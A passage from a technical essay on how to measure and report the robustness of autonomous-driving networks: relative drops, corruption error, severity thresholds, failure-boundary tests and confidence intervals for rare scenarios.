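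Papers on driving still often report relative drops. *PriorEye* (2026), which gives a driving network stored visual information about its location, reports that this cut the average performance drop under sensor disturbances from 20.6% to 13.9%. Those percentages alone don't show which version drives better with a dirty lens, because that also depends on each version's score without the disturbance.

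The mean score avoids the problem of weak baselines, but it depends on which conditions and severity levels are included. Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of simulated weather at five levels each. Over all 25 settings, BEVFusion-MIT averages 53.4 mAP and retains 80% of its clean score, but in the heaviest snow it scores 0.5 mAP. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) chose severity levels that avoid excessive drops because they thought such drops would make their conclusions less reliable. A mean over those levels isn't comparable with one that includes a near-total failure in snow.

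The order of the calculation also matters. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates AP once over a mixture of six disturbances instead of averaging six separate values. Pooling ranks detections from foggy and noisy scenes together by confidence. The result is a valid score for the mixture but not an mPC.

### Comparing with a reference model

Some disturbances are harder than others for every network, so a simple average can be dominated by the hardest ones. Corruption error deals with this by dividing a network's error by that of a fixed reference model. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which covers networks that build an overhead view from camera images, defines it for each type of disturbance as

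corruption error = sum of (1 − score) ÷ sum of (1 − reference model's score),

with both sums over three severity levels. The mean over all types is the mean corruption error (mCE), and a value below 100% is better than the reference.

With B as the reference, A's corruption error is 28 ÷ 46 = 61% in fog, 40 ÷ 52 = 77% in rain and 70 ÷ 64 = 109% at night. Its mCE is 82%. C's mCE is 151%, so its flat scores no longer give it an advantage.

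According to the 2024 benchmark, evaluators can choose other reference models. That choice can change the ranking. Suppose the reference is a LiDAR detector that misses 60% of pedestrians in fog and rain but only 10% at night. An extra miss at night now counts six times as much as one in fog or rain. A's mCE becomes 271% and B's 268%, so B narrowly wins.

Liu and colleagues calculate a related figure by dividing a network's score under each disturbance by the reference model's score, subtracting one and averaging the results. They tested four networks that draw detailed road maps from camera and LiDAR data, and used one of them, MapTR, as the reference. The mean scores below are each network's clean score multiplied by its published retention.

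| Network | Clean mAP | Retention | Mean mAP under disturbance | Gain over MapTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 | 0 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 | −4.5% |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 | 4.8% |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 | 4.3% |

HIMap has the best scores with and without disturbances, MapTR has the best retention, and GeMap has the largest average gain over the reference. GeMap beats HIMap on average gain because averaging ratios gives extra weight to the disturbances on which MapTR scores poorly.

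The names also cause confusion, because in image classification "relative corruption error" means a network's absolute drop divided by the reference model's drop. With B as the reference again, A's mean relative corruption error is 169%, although its ordinary mCE was a favourable 82%. *RECAP* (2026) still uses AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference and reports 34.1% for its own method and nearly 100% for ResNet-18, which is accurate on clean images. Since these figures depend only on drops, they don't establish whether the paper's method or ResNet-18 classifies disturbed images better.

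In 3D object detection, "corruption error" refers to the ordinary relative drop in accuracy, with no reference model. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also describes a LiDAR benchmark that calculates it from a detector's own clean and disturbed accuracy. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check their formulas.

### The worst scenario

An evaluator who cares most about the weakest condition can report the lowest scenario score, which is 30 for A, 36 for B and 20 for C. B ranks first by this measure, and C ranks last despite its perfect retention.

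*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which is about predicting time series rather than driving, uses the largest degradation instead of the lowest score. It averages the degradation over all severity levels within each scenario, then takes the scenario with the highest average. The worst scenario can differ between models, so the benchmark also reports each model's absolute error in its worst scenario.

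If all scenarios share a baseline, the scenario with the lowest score also has the largest drop. Matched pairs give each scenario its own baseline, so the lowest score and the largest drop can occur in different scenarios. Suppose rain lowers a detector's score from 50 to 40 at junctions and from 95 to 70 on motorways. The drop is larger on motorways, but the score in rain is lower at junctions. The motorway result is the better starting point for an engineer studying the effect of rain, and the junction result for one deciding where the car is least safe.

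A worst-scenario figure doesn't reflect improvements in other scenarios, and it can depend on a single scenario with few clips. It also can't improve when an evaluator adds scenarios, so a team that tests more thoroughly may report a lower figure for the same network.

The main formulas give these results for the three detectors, averaged over fog, rain and night except in the last row:

| Figure | A | B | C | Better of A and B |
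|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 54 | 46 | 20 | A |
| Absolute drop | 26 | 14 | 0 | B |
| Relative drop | 32.5% | 23.3% | 0% | B |
| Retention ratio | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.00 | B |
| mCE, with B as reference | 82% | 100% | 151% | A |
| Relative corruption error, with B as reference | 169% | 100% | 0% | B |
| Worst-scenario score | 30 | 36 | 20 | B |

B wins five of the seven rows, but four of those rows are versions of the same comparison between a detector and its own baseline, so the five wins are not separate pieces of evidence. C wins all four of the repeated comparisons.

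A is probably the better choice for detecting as many pedestrians as possible. It leads by 18 points in fog and 12 in rain and trails by 6 at night. If fog and rain are equally common, B detects more pedestrians overall in bad conditions only when more than about 71% of those pedestrians appear at night. Choosing B therefore requires a reason specific to night, such as a car that will mostly drive at night or a minimum score that applies there.

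### Keeping negative drops

Sometimes a network scores higher in a difficult condition than in the baseline, so the measured drop is negative. Mahin and colleagues set such drops to zero, which biases the average.

Suppose fog has no effect on a detector, but measurement error makes the measured drop +4 points half the time and −4 points the other half. The true average is 0. Setting negative values to zero raises the average to (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2 points. Running more tests doesn't remove this bias, because no negative errors remain to cancel the positive ones.

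Clipping adds more bias where the measurements are less precise. With errors of plus or minus 10 points, a scenario with no true loss would show an average loss of 5 after clipping. Rare scenarios tend to have the fewest clips and the largest errors, so clipping would make them look worse than common ones even if the network handled both equally well.

Clipping negative drops to zero also affects published results. The four drops that Mahin and colleagues list for Faster R-CNN average 21.4%, but their Weather Robustness Index of 0.804 implies an average loss of 19.6%. The two figures differ because the index includes the improvement in fog, which is clipped in the listed drops. An evaluator should report negative drops as measured.

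### Scenarios missing from the data

None of these formulas accounts for a scenario that nobody tested. The discount that Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2018 is an attempt to do so. For a network with 95% accuracy and the pairwise coverage of 32/57 from the motorway example, it gives

0.95 × 32/57 = 0.53.

Multiplying by coverage does not give the probability that the network is right, because it assumes that the network always fails outside the tested cells and that coverage equals the tested share of driving. Neither assumption has any support here. Coverage counts each pair of conditions as one cell, whether the pair occurs every day or once a year.

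The discounted score can also rise without the network improving. Adding the one photograph that the software proposed would raise coverage to 39/57 and the score to 0.65, if accuracy stayed at 95%. The discount could serve as a rough reminder to collect more data, but a team should keep it separate from accuracy.

Bounds are easier to defend. Let a be the accuracy in the tested part of operation and u the untested share. Accuracy in the untested part must be between 0 and 1, so overall accuracy lies between

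(1 − u) × a and (1 − u) × a + u.

If a is 0.95 and 10% of operation is untested, the lower bound is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the upper bound is 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955. The distance between them equals the untested share. If an engineer has good reason to think that accuracy in the untested part is at most 60%, they could lower the upper bound to 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915, as long as the report states that assumption.

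The calculation requires an estimate of u from records of where and when the vehicles drive, because u can't be estimated from the test data. The tested scenarios must also have the same weights as in operation. The calculation gives no upper bound for ADE, because the untested part could raise the average error without limit.

Even when the bounds are narrow, the network could fail every time in the small share of scenarios that were not tested. The report should therefore name those scenarios as well as give their total share.

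### One figure or several

A single figure lets a team rank twenty candidate networks, which a table of their scores in thirty scenarios doesn't do by itself. If the figure is an average, it also has less random error than the individual scores. For example, if nine scenario scores have independent errors of about 6 points each, their mean has an error of about 2 points.

A single figure also makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. Suppose a new network is no better than the old one, and a team compares them in 20 independent scenarios, using a test with a 5% chance of a false positive in each. The chance that at least one scenario shows a false improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team could make the new network look better by reporting only that scenario.

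But the choice of formula gives a team similar freedom. A's developers could advertise their mean score and B's developers their retention, and both claims would be true. Fixing the formula before the test prevents this, though it doesn't restore the information the average leaves out.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds repair modules to an existing detector without retraining it. One module raises the detector's average score under disturbance by only about 2.7 points, but it adds 20 points in snow, 20 in rain and 16 in fog, so the average understates its benefit to a team operating in a snowy city. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the new method improves AP under disturbance in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and type of road user. In the remaining combination, one detector's already very low AP for pedestrians falls from 4.19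 to 3.87.

A summary score also doesn't identify what to repair, since two similar drops in score could need different repairs. *Safe2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark, found that weather changes both the number and the kinds of mistakes driving networks make. On stormy nights, the camera-only network SimLingo committed many more lane and road-layout infractions. LEAD, which also uses radar and LiDAR, didn't have this increase but failed in other ways.

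It seems best to rank candidates during development by one figure, chosen in advance, and to require the separate scores for any safety decision. The mean score is usually better for this ranking than retention, because a weak baseline can't improve it. Michaelis and colleagues similarly rank detectors by mPC but require every submission to include the clean score and rPC.

A minimum report would contain:

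- the baseline condition and its score
- the score in every scenario, including any that improved
- the worst scenario and its score
- the weight of each scenario in any average
- the untested share of operation, with the untested scenarios named

For A and B, with invented weights for the pedestrians that the car meets, the report could look like this:

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | A | B |
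|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight (baseline) | 60% | 80 | 60 |
| Fog | 2% | 72 | 54 |
| Rain | 8% | 60 | 48 |
| Night (worst for both) | 20% | 30 | 36 |
| Snow | 10% | Untested | Untested |

A's tested scenarios contribute 0.60 × 80 + 0.02 × 72 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.20 × 30 = 60.2 points. Its overall score is therefore between 60.2 and 70.2, depending on how it does in snow. B's is between 48.1 and 58.1. A detects more pedestrians overall even if it misses all of those in snow and B detects them all. However, A misses 70% of pedestrians at night.

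## Finding the point at which each scenario fails

A network's score in fog usually comes from one density of fog or from an average over several. Neither figure tells an engineer how dense the fog can become before performance is unacceptable. That takes a severity curve, which plots the score against the strength of the disturbance. Suppose two pedestrian detectors find these shares of pedestrians as visibility falls:

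| Detector | Clear | 400 m | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 89% | 86% | 78% | 30% |
| E | 90% | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% |

D does better than E in a test at 100 metres, losing 12 points while E loses 18, but at 50 metres D loses 60 points and E only 24. E also has the higher average over the four foggy levels, 75% against about 71%, although D is better at three of the four.

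Rankings also change with severity in real tests. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add weather and artistic styles to pictures in gradual steps, and tested more than 40 image classifiers. A classifier called ViT beat its rivals when the painting style was weak but did worse than them when it was strong. In a separate weather test, another classifier stayed at about 95% accuracy up to strength 1.5 and began to decline at 2.0, most of all in fog. A single test at 1.5 would have made fog look harmless. These strengths are settings of the image generator, so they don't correspond to a visibility in metres.

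### From a curve to a threshold

Dünkel and colleagues define a failure point for each image, which is the lowest strength at which the classifier gets that image wrong. A failure threshold for a driving scenario applies the same idea to a score over many clips. Finding one takes four steps:

1. Choose one factor to vary, preferably one with a physical unit, such as visibility in metres.
2. Fix the limit before the test, either as a score (at least 75% of pedestrians found) or as a loss from the baseline (error at most 15% higher).
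3. Test several levels of the factor in each scenario and keep everything else the same.
4. Find the two neighbouring levels between which the score crosses the limit.

The last step gives a range. A straight line between the two levels gives an estimate within it:

threshold = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × (L − y₁) ÷ (y₂ − y₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the levels, y₁ and y₂ the scores there and L the limit. With a limit of 75%, D's threshold is a visibility of about 97 metres and E's is 150 metres. D therefore copes with denser fog, but it collapses soon after its threshold while E declines slowly. An engineer needs to know both where the limit falls and how bad the failures beyond it are.

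If the score never crosses the limit, the threshold is beyond the tested range, and the strongest level tested is only a lower bound on it. If the score crosses the limit several times, no single threshold describes the network.

### Noise thresholds for Alpamayo R1

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, measured a severity curve for Alpamayo R1, a driving network with 10 billion parameters from NVIDIA, where they both work. From camera images and the car's recent motion, it predicts a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances. Four were levels of random pixel noise, two changed the brightness and two added fog. ADE over all clips rose with noise as follows:

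| Noise level | Clean | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 2.00 m | 2.01 m | 2.07 m | 2.16 m | 2.30 m |

They describe the increase as roughly linear, at 0.0048 metres per unit of noise, and offer this as a rule of thumb for assessing risk. But the last three 20-unit increases in noise add 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 metres, so the curve is getting steeper and a straight line would probably underestimate the error at noise levels above 70. Fog had less effect. The denser of the two levels, meant to represent a visibility of about 100 metres, raised ADE by less than 5%.

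Their second paper, *When and How Severely*, defines each scenario's noise threshold as the highest tested noise level at which mean ADE stays below 1.15 times its clean value. The threshold for all clips together is 50. The table shows the threshold for each scenario, with 95% intervals obtained by resampling the clips.

| Scenario | Clips | Clean ADE | Allowance | Threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
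| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 0.29 m | 30 | 30–70 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 50–70 |

According to the paper, a single limit of 50 is too cautious for four of the six scenarios with at least 30 clips, because those four could tolerate at least 40% more noise.

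### Whether the overall limit is too cautious

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The overall threshold is 50 only because the test had no noise level between 50 and 70. At 70, the overall ADE is 2.30 metres, which is 1.15 times the clean value to the precision reported. On the 1,558 clips from named scenarios, ADE at 70 is 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres over the limit of 2.209. If error on those clips rises between 50 and 70 as fast as it does on the full set, they cross the limit at a noise level of about 69. The gap between the overall threshold and the "looser" scenarios then shrinks from 20 units to about one, although the looser scenarios could have thresholds well above 70.

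*Lost in Fog* also tests whether writing explanations improves the path. In those results, ADE rises from 2.01 metres on clean images to 2.23 at noise 70, an 11% increase that would put the overall threshold at 70 or above.

The intervals don't support a clear difference either, since those of all four looser scenarios include 50. When the researchers resampled the clips, the threshold was 70 in only 56.2% of resamples for stop signals and 58.0% for intersections, but in 86.6% for passing and 97.5% for turning right. The right-turn threshold has the strongest statistical support but is the least believable, because ADE for right turns fell as noise increased. The paper attributes this drop to the small sample of 40 clips.

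*When and How Severely* also reports that the gap persists with limits of 10% and 20%. A 20% limit, however, allows the overall ADE to rise to 2.40 metres, and it reaches only 2.30 metres at 70, the highest noise level tested. The overall threshold would then be 70, and no scenario could have a higher one.

The percentage limit allows a larger increase in error for scenarios with a large clean error: 0.37 metres in stop-signal scenes but only 0.20 metres in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj listed stop-signal scenes among the most degraded in their first paper, with an increase of up to 0.36 metres, ahead of 0.34 metres for following a vehicle. Their second paper counts stop-signal scenes among the more tolerant because that 0.36-metre increase is just under the 0.37-metre limit. With an allowance of 0.35 metres everywhere, stop-signal scenes would probably fail at noise 70, while following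 a vehicle and lane keeping would pass. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% limit "reasonable but arbitrary" in the second paper, and here the choice of limit determines which scenarios look robust.

The overall limit may be too lenient for nudging right, where the car edges around an obstacle. ADE in this scenario rose by 1.13 metres, or 58%, at noise 70, but the scenario accounts for only seven of the 1,996 clips, so it barely affects the overall figure. Seven clips are too few to establish a threshold, but for safety, finding out whether the limit is too lenient here matters more than finding out whether it is too strict at intersections. Testing more clips of this manoeuvre, and every scenario at noise levels of 60, 80 and 90, would answer both questions better than further analysis of the existing runs.

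### How far the path changes when it fails

*When and How Severely* also measures the size of the failures by comparing the path predicted from disturbed images with the path predicted from clean ones. It considers only the 5,443 runs in which the written explanation changed too. In these runs the two paths differed by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

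The deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points, so it can be much larger than the distance at any one point. A constant shift of 1 metre, for example, gives a deviation of 8 metres. A deviation of 5 metres can come from a constant shift of about 0.6 metres, or from a steady drift that reaches 1.1 metres at the end of the path. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation of more than 5 metres as enough to put a car several lanes away from its own at motorway speed.

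The second paper sorts the deviations by size by fitting a mixture of bell curves to them. Six curves fit best, with averages from 5.3 to 124.2 metres, and the paper calls them severity bands and interprets them as distinct outcomes. A single smooth distribution with a long tail can also require several bell curves, so the bands may just be convenient cut-offs. They still show differences in severity that the mean hides. Noise at level 70 and excess brightness cause similar average deviations, 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but 7.5% of the changed-explanation runs with noise fall in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% of those with excess brightness.

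The next table shows the share of runs in the top two bands for the five largest scenarios. The last column gives those runs as a share of all disturbed runs in the scenario. This share is a minimum because it leaves out any large deviations where the explanation stayed the same.

| Scenario | Runs with a changed explanation | Top two bands, share of changed runs | Top two bands, share of all runs |
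|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 450 of 1,704 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 1,501 of 3,800 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 512 of 1,416 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Intersection | 981 of 2,752 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Stop signal | 602 of 2,416 | 11.8% | 2.9% |

Large deviations are about four times as common in stop-signal scenes as in lane keeping by either count, although stop-signal scenes have the higher noise threshold. The paper's reasoning is that traffic lights remain visible through heavy noise, so failures there are rare, but a failure reverses the choice between stopping and driving on. The claim about reversal is plausible. The claim that failures are rare fits stop signals less well than it seems, and it does not fit intersections, where the explanation changed in 36% of runs, compared with 26% in lane keeping. The thresholds also come from noise alone, whereas the bands combine all eight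 disturbances.

A larger deviation isn't necessarily more dangerous. If a car at 20 km/h drives on instead of braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the deviation is about 140 metres, which is in the top band. If a car drifts sideways by a full lane width of 3.5 metres, the deviation is only about 16 metres, close to the average of the second-lowest band. Drifting into oncoming traffic could easily be worse than failing to stop, so the bands can't show that lane keeping fails mildly. The paper acknowledges that it has no data on collisions or broken traffic rules and calls the top bands a proxy.

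Some of the changes may also occur because the network picks each word partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, which makes the results repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change which of two similarly likely words the network picks. At noise level 10, the explanation changed in 18.1% of runs while ADE rose by only 0.01 metres. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how often the explanation changes without any disturbance.

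### Where the scenario labels came from

The two papers give different origins for the scenario labels. *Lost in Fog* says they came from "ground-truth (clean)" explanations, apparently the ones Alpamayo R1 itself wrote for undisturbed images. The second paper says they came from the dataset's metadata, which is supposed to name each clip's main manoeuvre. Each of the five largest scenarios has the same number of clips in both papers, so the labels are almost certainly the same.

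NVIDIA's late-2025 description of the dataset lists each clip's country, month, hour, vehicle type and sensors, but not its manoeuvre. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* later announced the release of reasoning labels for the dataset. These labels could be the source of the manoeuvre information, though neither paper confirms this.

The origin of the labels matters because labels written by the tested network can hide its worst failures, as SCOUT's labels could for the vehicle that supplied its input. If Alpamayo R1 missed a red light even in a clean image and generated an explanation for keeping the lane, the clip would count as lane keeping and the stop-signal score would improve. The clip's large error would also raise the clean ADE for lane keeping, which would increase the extra error that the 15% rule allows in that scenario. A second network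 tested in the same way would sort the clips differently, so the two networks' stop-signal thresholds would be based on different scenes. Checking a few hundred clips by hand would show how much this affects the published thresholds.

### Failure-boundary profiles

Both Alpamayo R1 studies compare predicted paths with recordings, so neither can tell whether the car would have hit anything. Bulat and colleagues look for thresholds in closed-loop tests, mostly in the CARLA simulator. They change one measured factor at a time, such as the width of a gap between parked cars, and draw two curves for each driving system:

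- commitment, the probability that the car attempts the passage
- competence, the probability that it gets through without touching anything

They call the two curves together a failure-boundary profile. The boundary on each curve is the value at which the probability crosses one half. If a larger value makes the task easier, they fit the curve

P(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

where x is the factor, x* the boundary and β the steepness. When every run fails below a certain width and every run succeeds above it, there is no slope to fit, and they report the two neighbouring widths and the midpoint between them.

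The distance between the two boundaries shows whether the car attempts gaps it can't pass through cleanly. A car that attempts gaps down to 2.2 metres but passes cleanly only above 2.5 is likely to hit something when the gap is between those widths. A car with both boundaries at 3.1 metres hits nothing, although it doesn't attempt some gaps it could fit through.

### The corridor test

In one test, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car's body is 1.84 metres wide, and it needs 2.30 metres with its mirrors and a safety margin. Eight widths therefore count as passable and four as blocked. Each system drove every width three times, so each had 12 blocked runs.

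| System | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Blocked runs: stopped | Blocked runs: contact | Mean driving score, blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Always attempts | 2.90 m | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |
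| SimLingo | Always attempts | 3.38 m | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs but had the highest driving score, at 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A car that correctly stops at a blockage earns no further credit for route completion. In one pair of runs at the fully closed corridor, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed through and scored 54.5.

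Systems that push through don't always score higher than those that stop, however. BridgeDrive also made contact in all 12 blocked runs, and its average of 36.1 is below that of every system that stopped. The driving score is therefore not consistently biased towards collisions, but it doesn't show whether a system stopped or drove into the obstacle. An engineer who used it to measure the loss from a narrower corridor could mistake a less safe result for a safer one.

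### Decision accuracy

Because each test is labelled passable or blocked, Bulat and colleagues can score the car's choice directly. Decision accuracy is

½ × (share of passable runs completed cleanly + share of blocked runs in which the car stops).

A car that always stops scores 0.50, and one that never stops scores at most 0.50. The overall figures average three tests with equal weight: the corridor and two left turns across oncoming traffic, where the car should cross if the gap between vehicles is long enough and wait if it isn't.

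| System | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 0.74 | 0.67–0.81 | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.68 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 (best of three versions) | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 72.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 0.49 | 0.41–0.57 | 59.5 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 0.39–0.49 | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 | 0.19–0.36 | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 0.18–0.35 | 71.8 |

Four of the six learned systems score below a car that never moves. Oncoming traffic is a large part of the reason. In the 29 runs where the gaps in oncoming traffic were too short, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times, BridgeDrive three times and the other learned systems never. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD stopped reliably at a blocked corridor, so stopping for a stationary obstacle does not guarantee that a system will wait for moving traffic.

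The labels depend on conventions. A corridor of 2.07 metres counts as blocked even though it is wider than the car and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without contact. A gap in traffic counts as long enough only if it leaves half a second to spare. When the researchers changed these rules, the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest, but the order in the middle changed.

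Decision accuracy can also hide a loss of caution, because it averages the share of passable gaps the robot clears with the share of blocked gaps where it stops. The researchers ran a similar test on a warehouse robot, with gaps between stacks of cartons. The original network passed cleanly in 11 of 35 passable runs and stopped in all 15 blocked ones, for a score of ½ × (0.31 + 1) = 0.66. After further training on other obstacles, it passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but hit the stacks in all 15 blocked ones, for a score of 0.50. Yet its decision accuracy averaged over three kinds of obstacle rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A team that looked only at that average would have thought the robot had improved, when it had in fact lost the ability to stop. The shares of clean passes and correct stops therefore belong in the report alongside the average.

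### What each design can establish

The Alpamayo R1 design covers many real streets with little computation. Testing the 1,996 clips took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, including the test without explanations, and the same clips could be used to test any disturbance that software can add to an image. The design can identify manoeuvres in which the predicted path is unusually sensitive to noise, but it can't establish that a car is safe below a threshold. The predicted path never changes what the camera records next, and the 15% limit has no known relationship to collisions.

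A failure boundary has a clearer meaning because it refers to contact with an obstacle and has a unit that a road engineer can measure. But it applies to a narrow set of scenes. SimLingo needed a gap of 3.38 metres to pass cleanly between the two parked cars on one simulated road, but only 2.44 metres in a similar test with a vending machine and street barriers. The width it needs evidently depends on the objects.

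Some systems have no useful boundary, and for these the full curve is more informative than its crossing point. In a test where a vending machine and two bins were placed progressively further into the road, TFv6 did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, starting with those where nothing was in its lane. It passed every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. In the left-turn tests, several systems collided at long gaps as well as short ones. When the speed of the traffic varied, TFv6's competence boundary was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds.

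A 50% success rate is also a convenient threshold for comparing systems, but it is a poor safety limit because a car at its competence boundary fails to pass cleanly half the time. The fitted curve reaches 99% at x* + 4.6/β. If a system's boundary is 2.84 metres and its success rate rises to 90% within the next 10 centimetres, β is about 22 per metre and the 99% point is about 3.05 metres. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and three runs at each width are too few to tell whether the failure rate at 3.05 metres is 1% or 10%.

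An engineer could combine the two designs by running the corridor test in clear weather and at several densities of fog, then reporting how far each boundary moves. If fog shifted the competence boundary from 2.84 to 3.10 metres, the car would need 26 centimetres more clearance. If the commitment boundary moved by the same amount, the car would have become more cautious as its view got worse. If the commitment boundary stayed at 2.82 metres, the car would keep attempting gaps that it could no longer pass cleanly.

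## How certain a figure for a rare scenario is

The scenarios that matter most for safety usually have the fewest clips, so the performance drops measured for them are the least certain. The sign classifier in the earlier examples gets 98% right in daylight and 60% at night. If the night score comes from 18 correct answers in 30 clips, another 30 night clips could easily give 50% or 70%, and the measured drop would be 48 or 28 points instead of 38.

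### The interval around one score

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share of correct answers, the Wilson interval is a good default. If p is the observed share, n the number of clips and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

An observed score of 60% gives these intervals:

| Correct clips | 95% interval |
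|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 18 of 30 | 42% to 75% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 180 of 300 | 54% to 65% |

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small tests. If a network gets all 30 clips right, this interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason, and *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) finds that Wilson's performs well even for quite small samples.

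If a network has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. This rule, called the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − f)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the failure rate f. For example, a network with no failures in 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time.

### How many clips a comparison needs

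Suppose a team wants to detect a drop from 98% to 90%, with the same number of clips, n, in each condition. The standard error of the measured drop (its typical random error) is

√((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n) = √(0.1096/n).

For the 95% interval to exclude zero, the measured drop must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So

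n = (2.80 ÷ 0.08)² × 0.1096 ≈ 135 clips in each condition.

Detecting a drop from 98% to 96% would take about 1,140 clips. Xu and colleagues found a 0.03% share for long-tail driving, so a random sample would need about 450,000 clips to contain 135 long-tail ones.

### Frames from one clip

All these calculations assume independent trials. Consecutive frames show the same street, weather and pedestrians, so a network that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

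Take five night clips of 100 frames each, on which a network scores 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 15%. Its average is 80%. Treating the 500 frames as independent gives an interval of 76% to 83%, although a single bad clip caused most of the errors. The bootstrap avoids this mistake if the evaluator resamples whole clips:

1. Draw five clips at random from the five, putting each one back after it is drawn. One draw might be clips 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5.
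2. Calculate the score over all frames in the drawn clips, counting a clip twice if it came up twice. This draw gives (100 + 95 + 95 + 90 + 15) ÷ 5 = 79%.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval here is 47% to 99%. About a third of the draws leave out the bad clip, and about a quarter include it more than once.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a driving dataset, instead of their 6,019 frames. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of networks that predict video, compared the two approaches on about 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Resampling videos instead of trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, equivalent to having less than a quarter as many independent trials.

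Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested LiDAR detectors to see whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition, such as clear weather, also held in another, such as rain. The test was conclusive in 168 of 240 cases when they treated frames as independent, but in only 5 when they treated whole recorded sequences, or scenes, as the independent units. Their 968 rain frames come from 24 scenes, of which 9 to 12 were available for each test. At the error rate they chose, even 12 scenes with no wrong detections could only have shown that the share of wrong detections was below about 26%. The scenes may not be fully independent either, because some come from the same drive.

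The bootstrap is also unreliable with small samples, because it can only reuse the clips it has. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations of language models and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items. The range of 47% to 99% from five clips is therefore probably still too narrow. An evaluator with few clips can instead mark each one as a pass or a fail and use the Wilson interval. Four passes out of five give 38% to 96%, but this is a range for the share of clips passed, not the share of frames. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

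### Ratios and paired tests

A retention ratio has two uncertain parts, the scenario score p₁ from n₁ clips and the baseline score p₀ from n₀ clips. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)).

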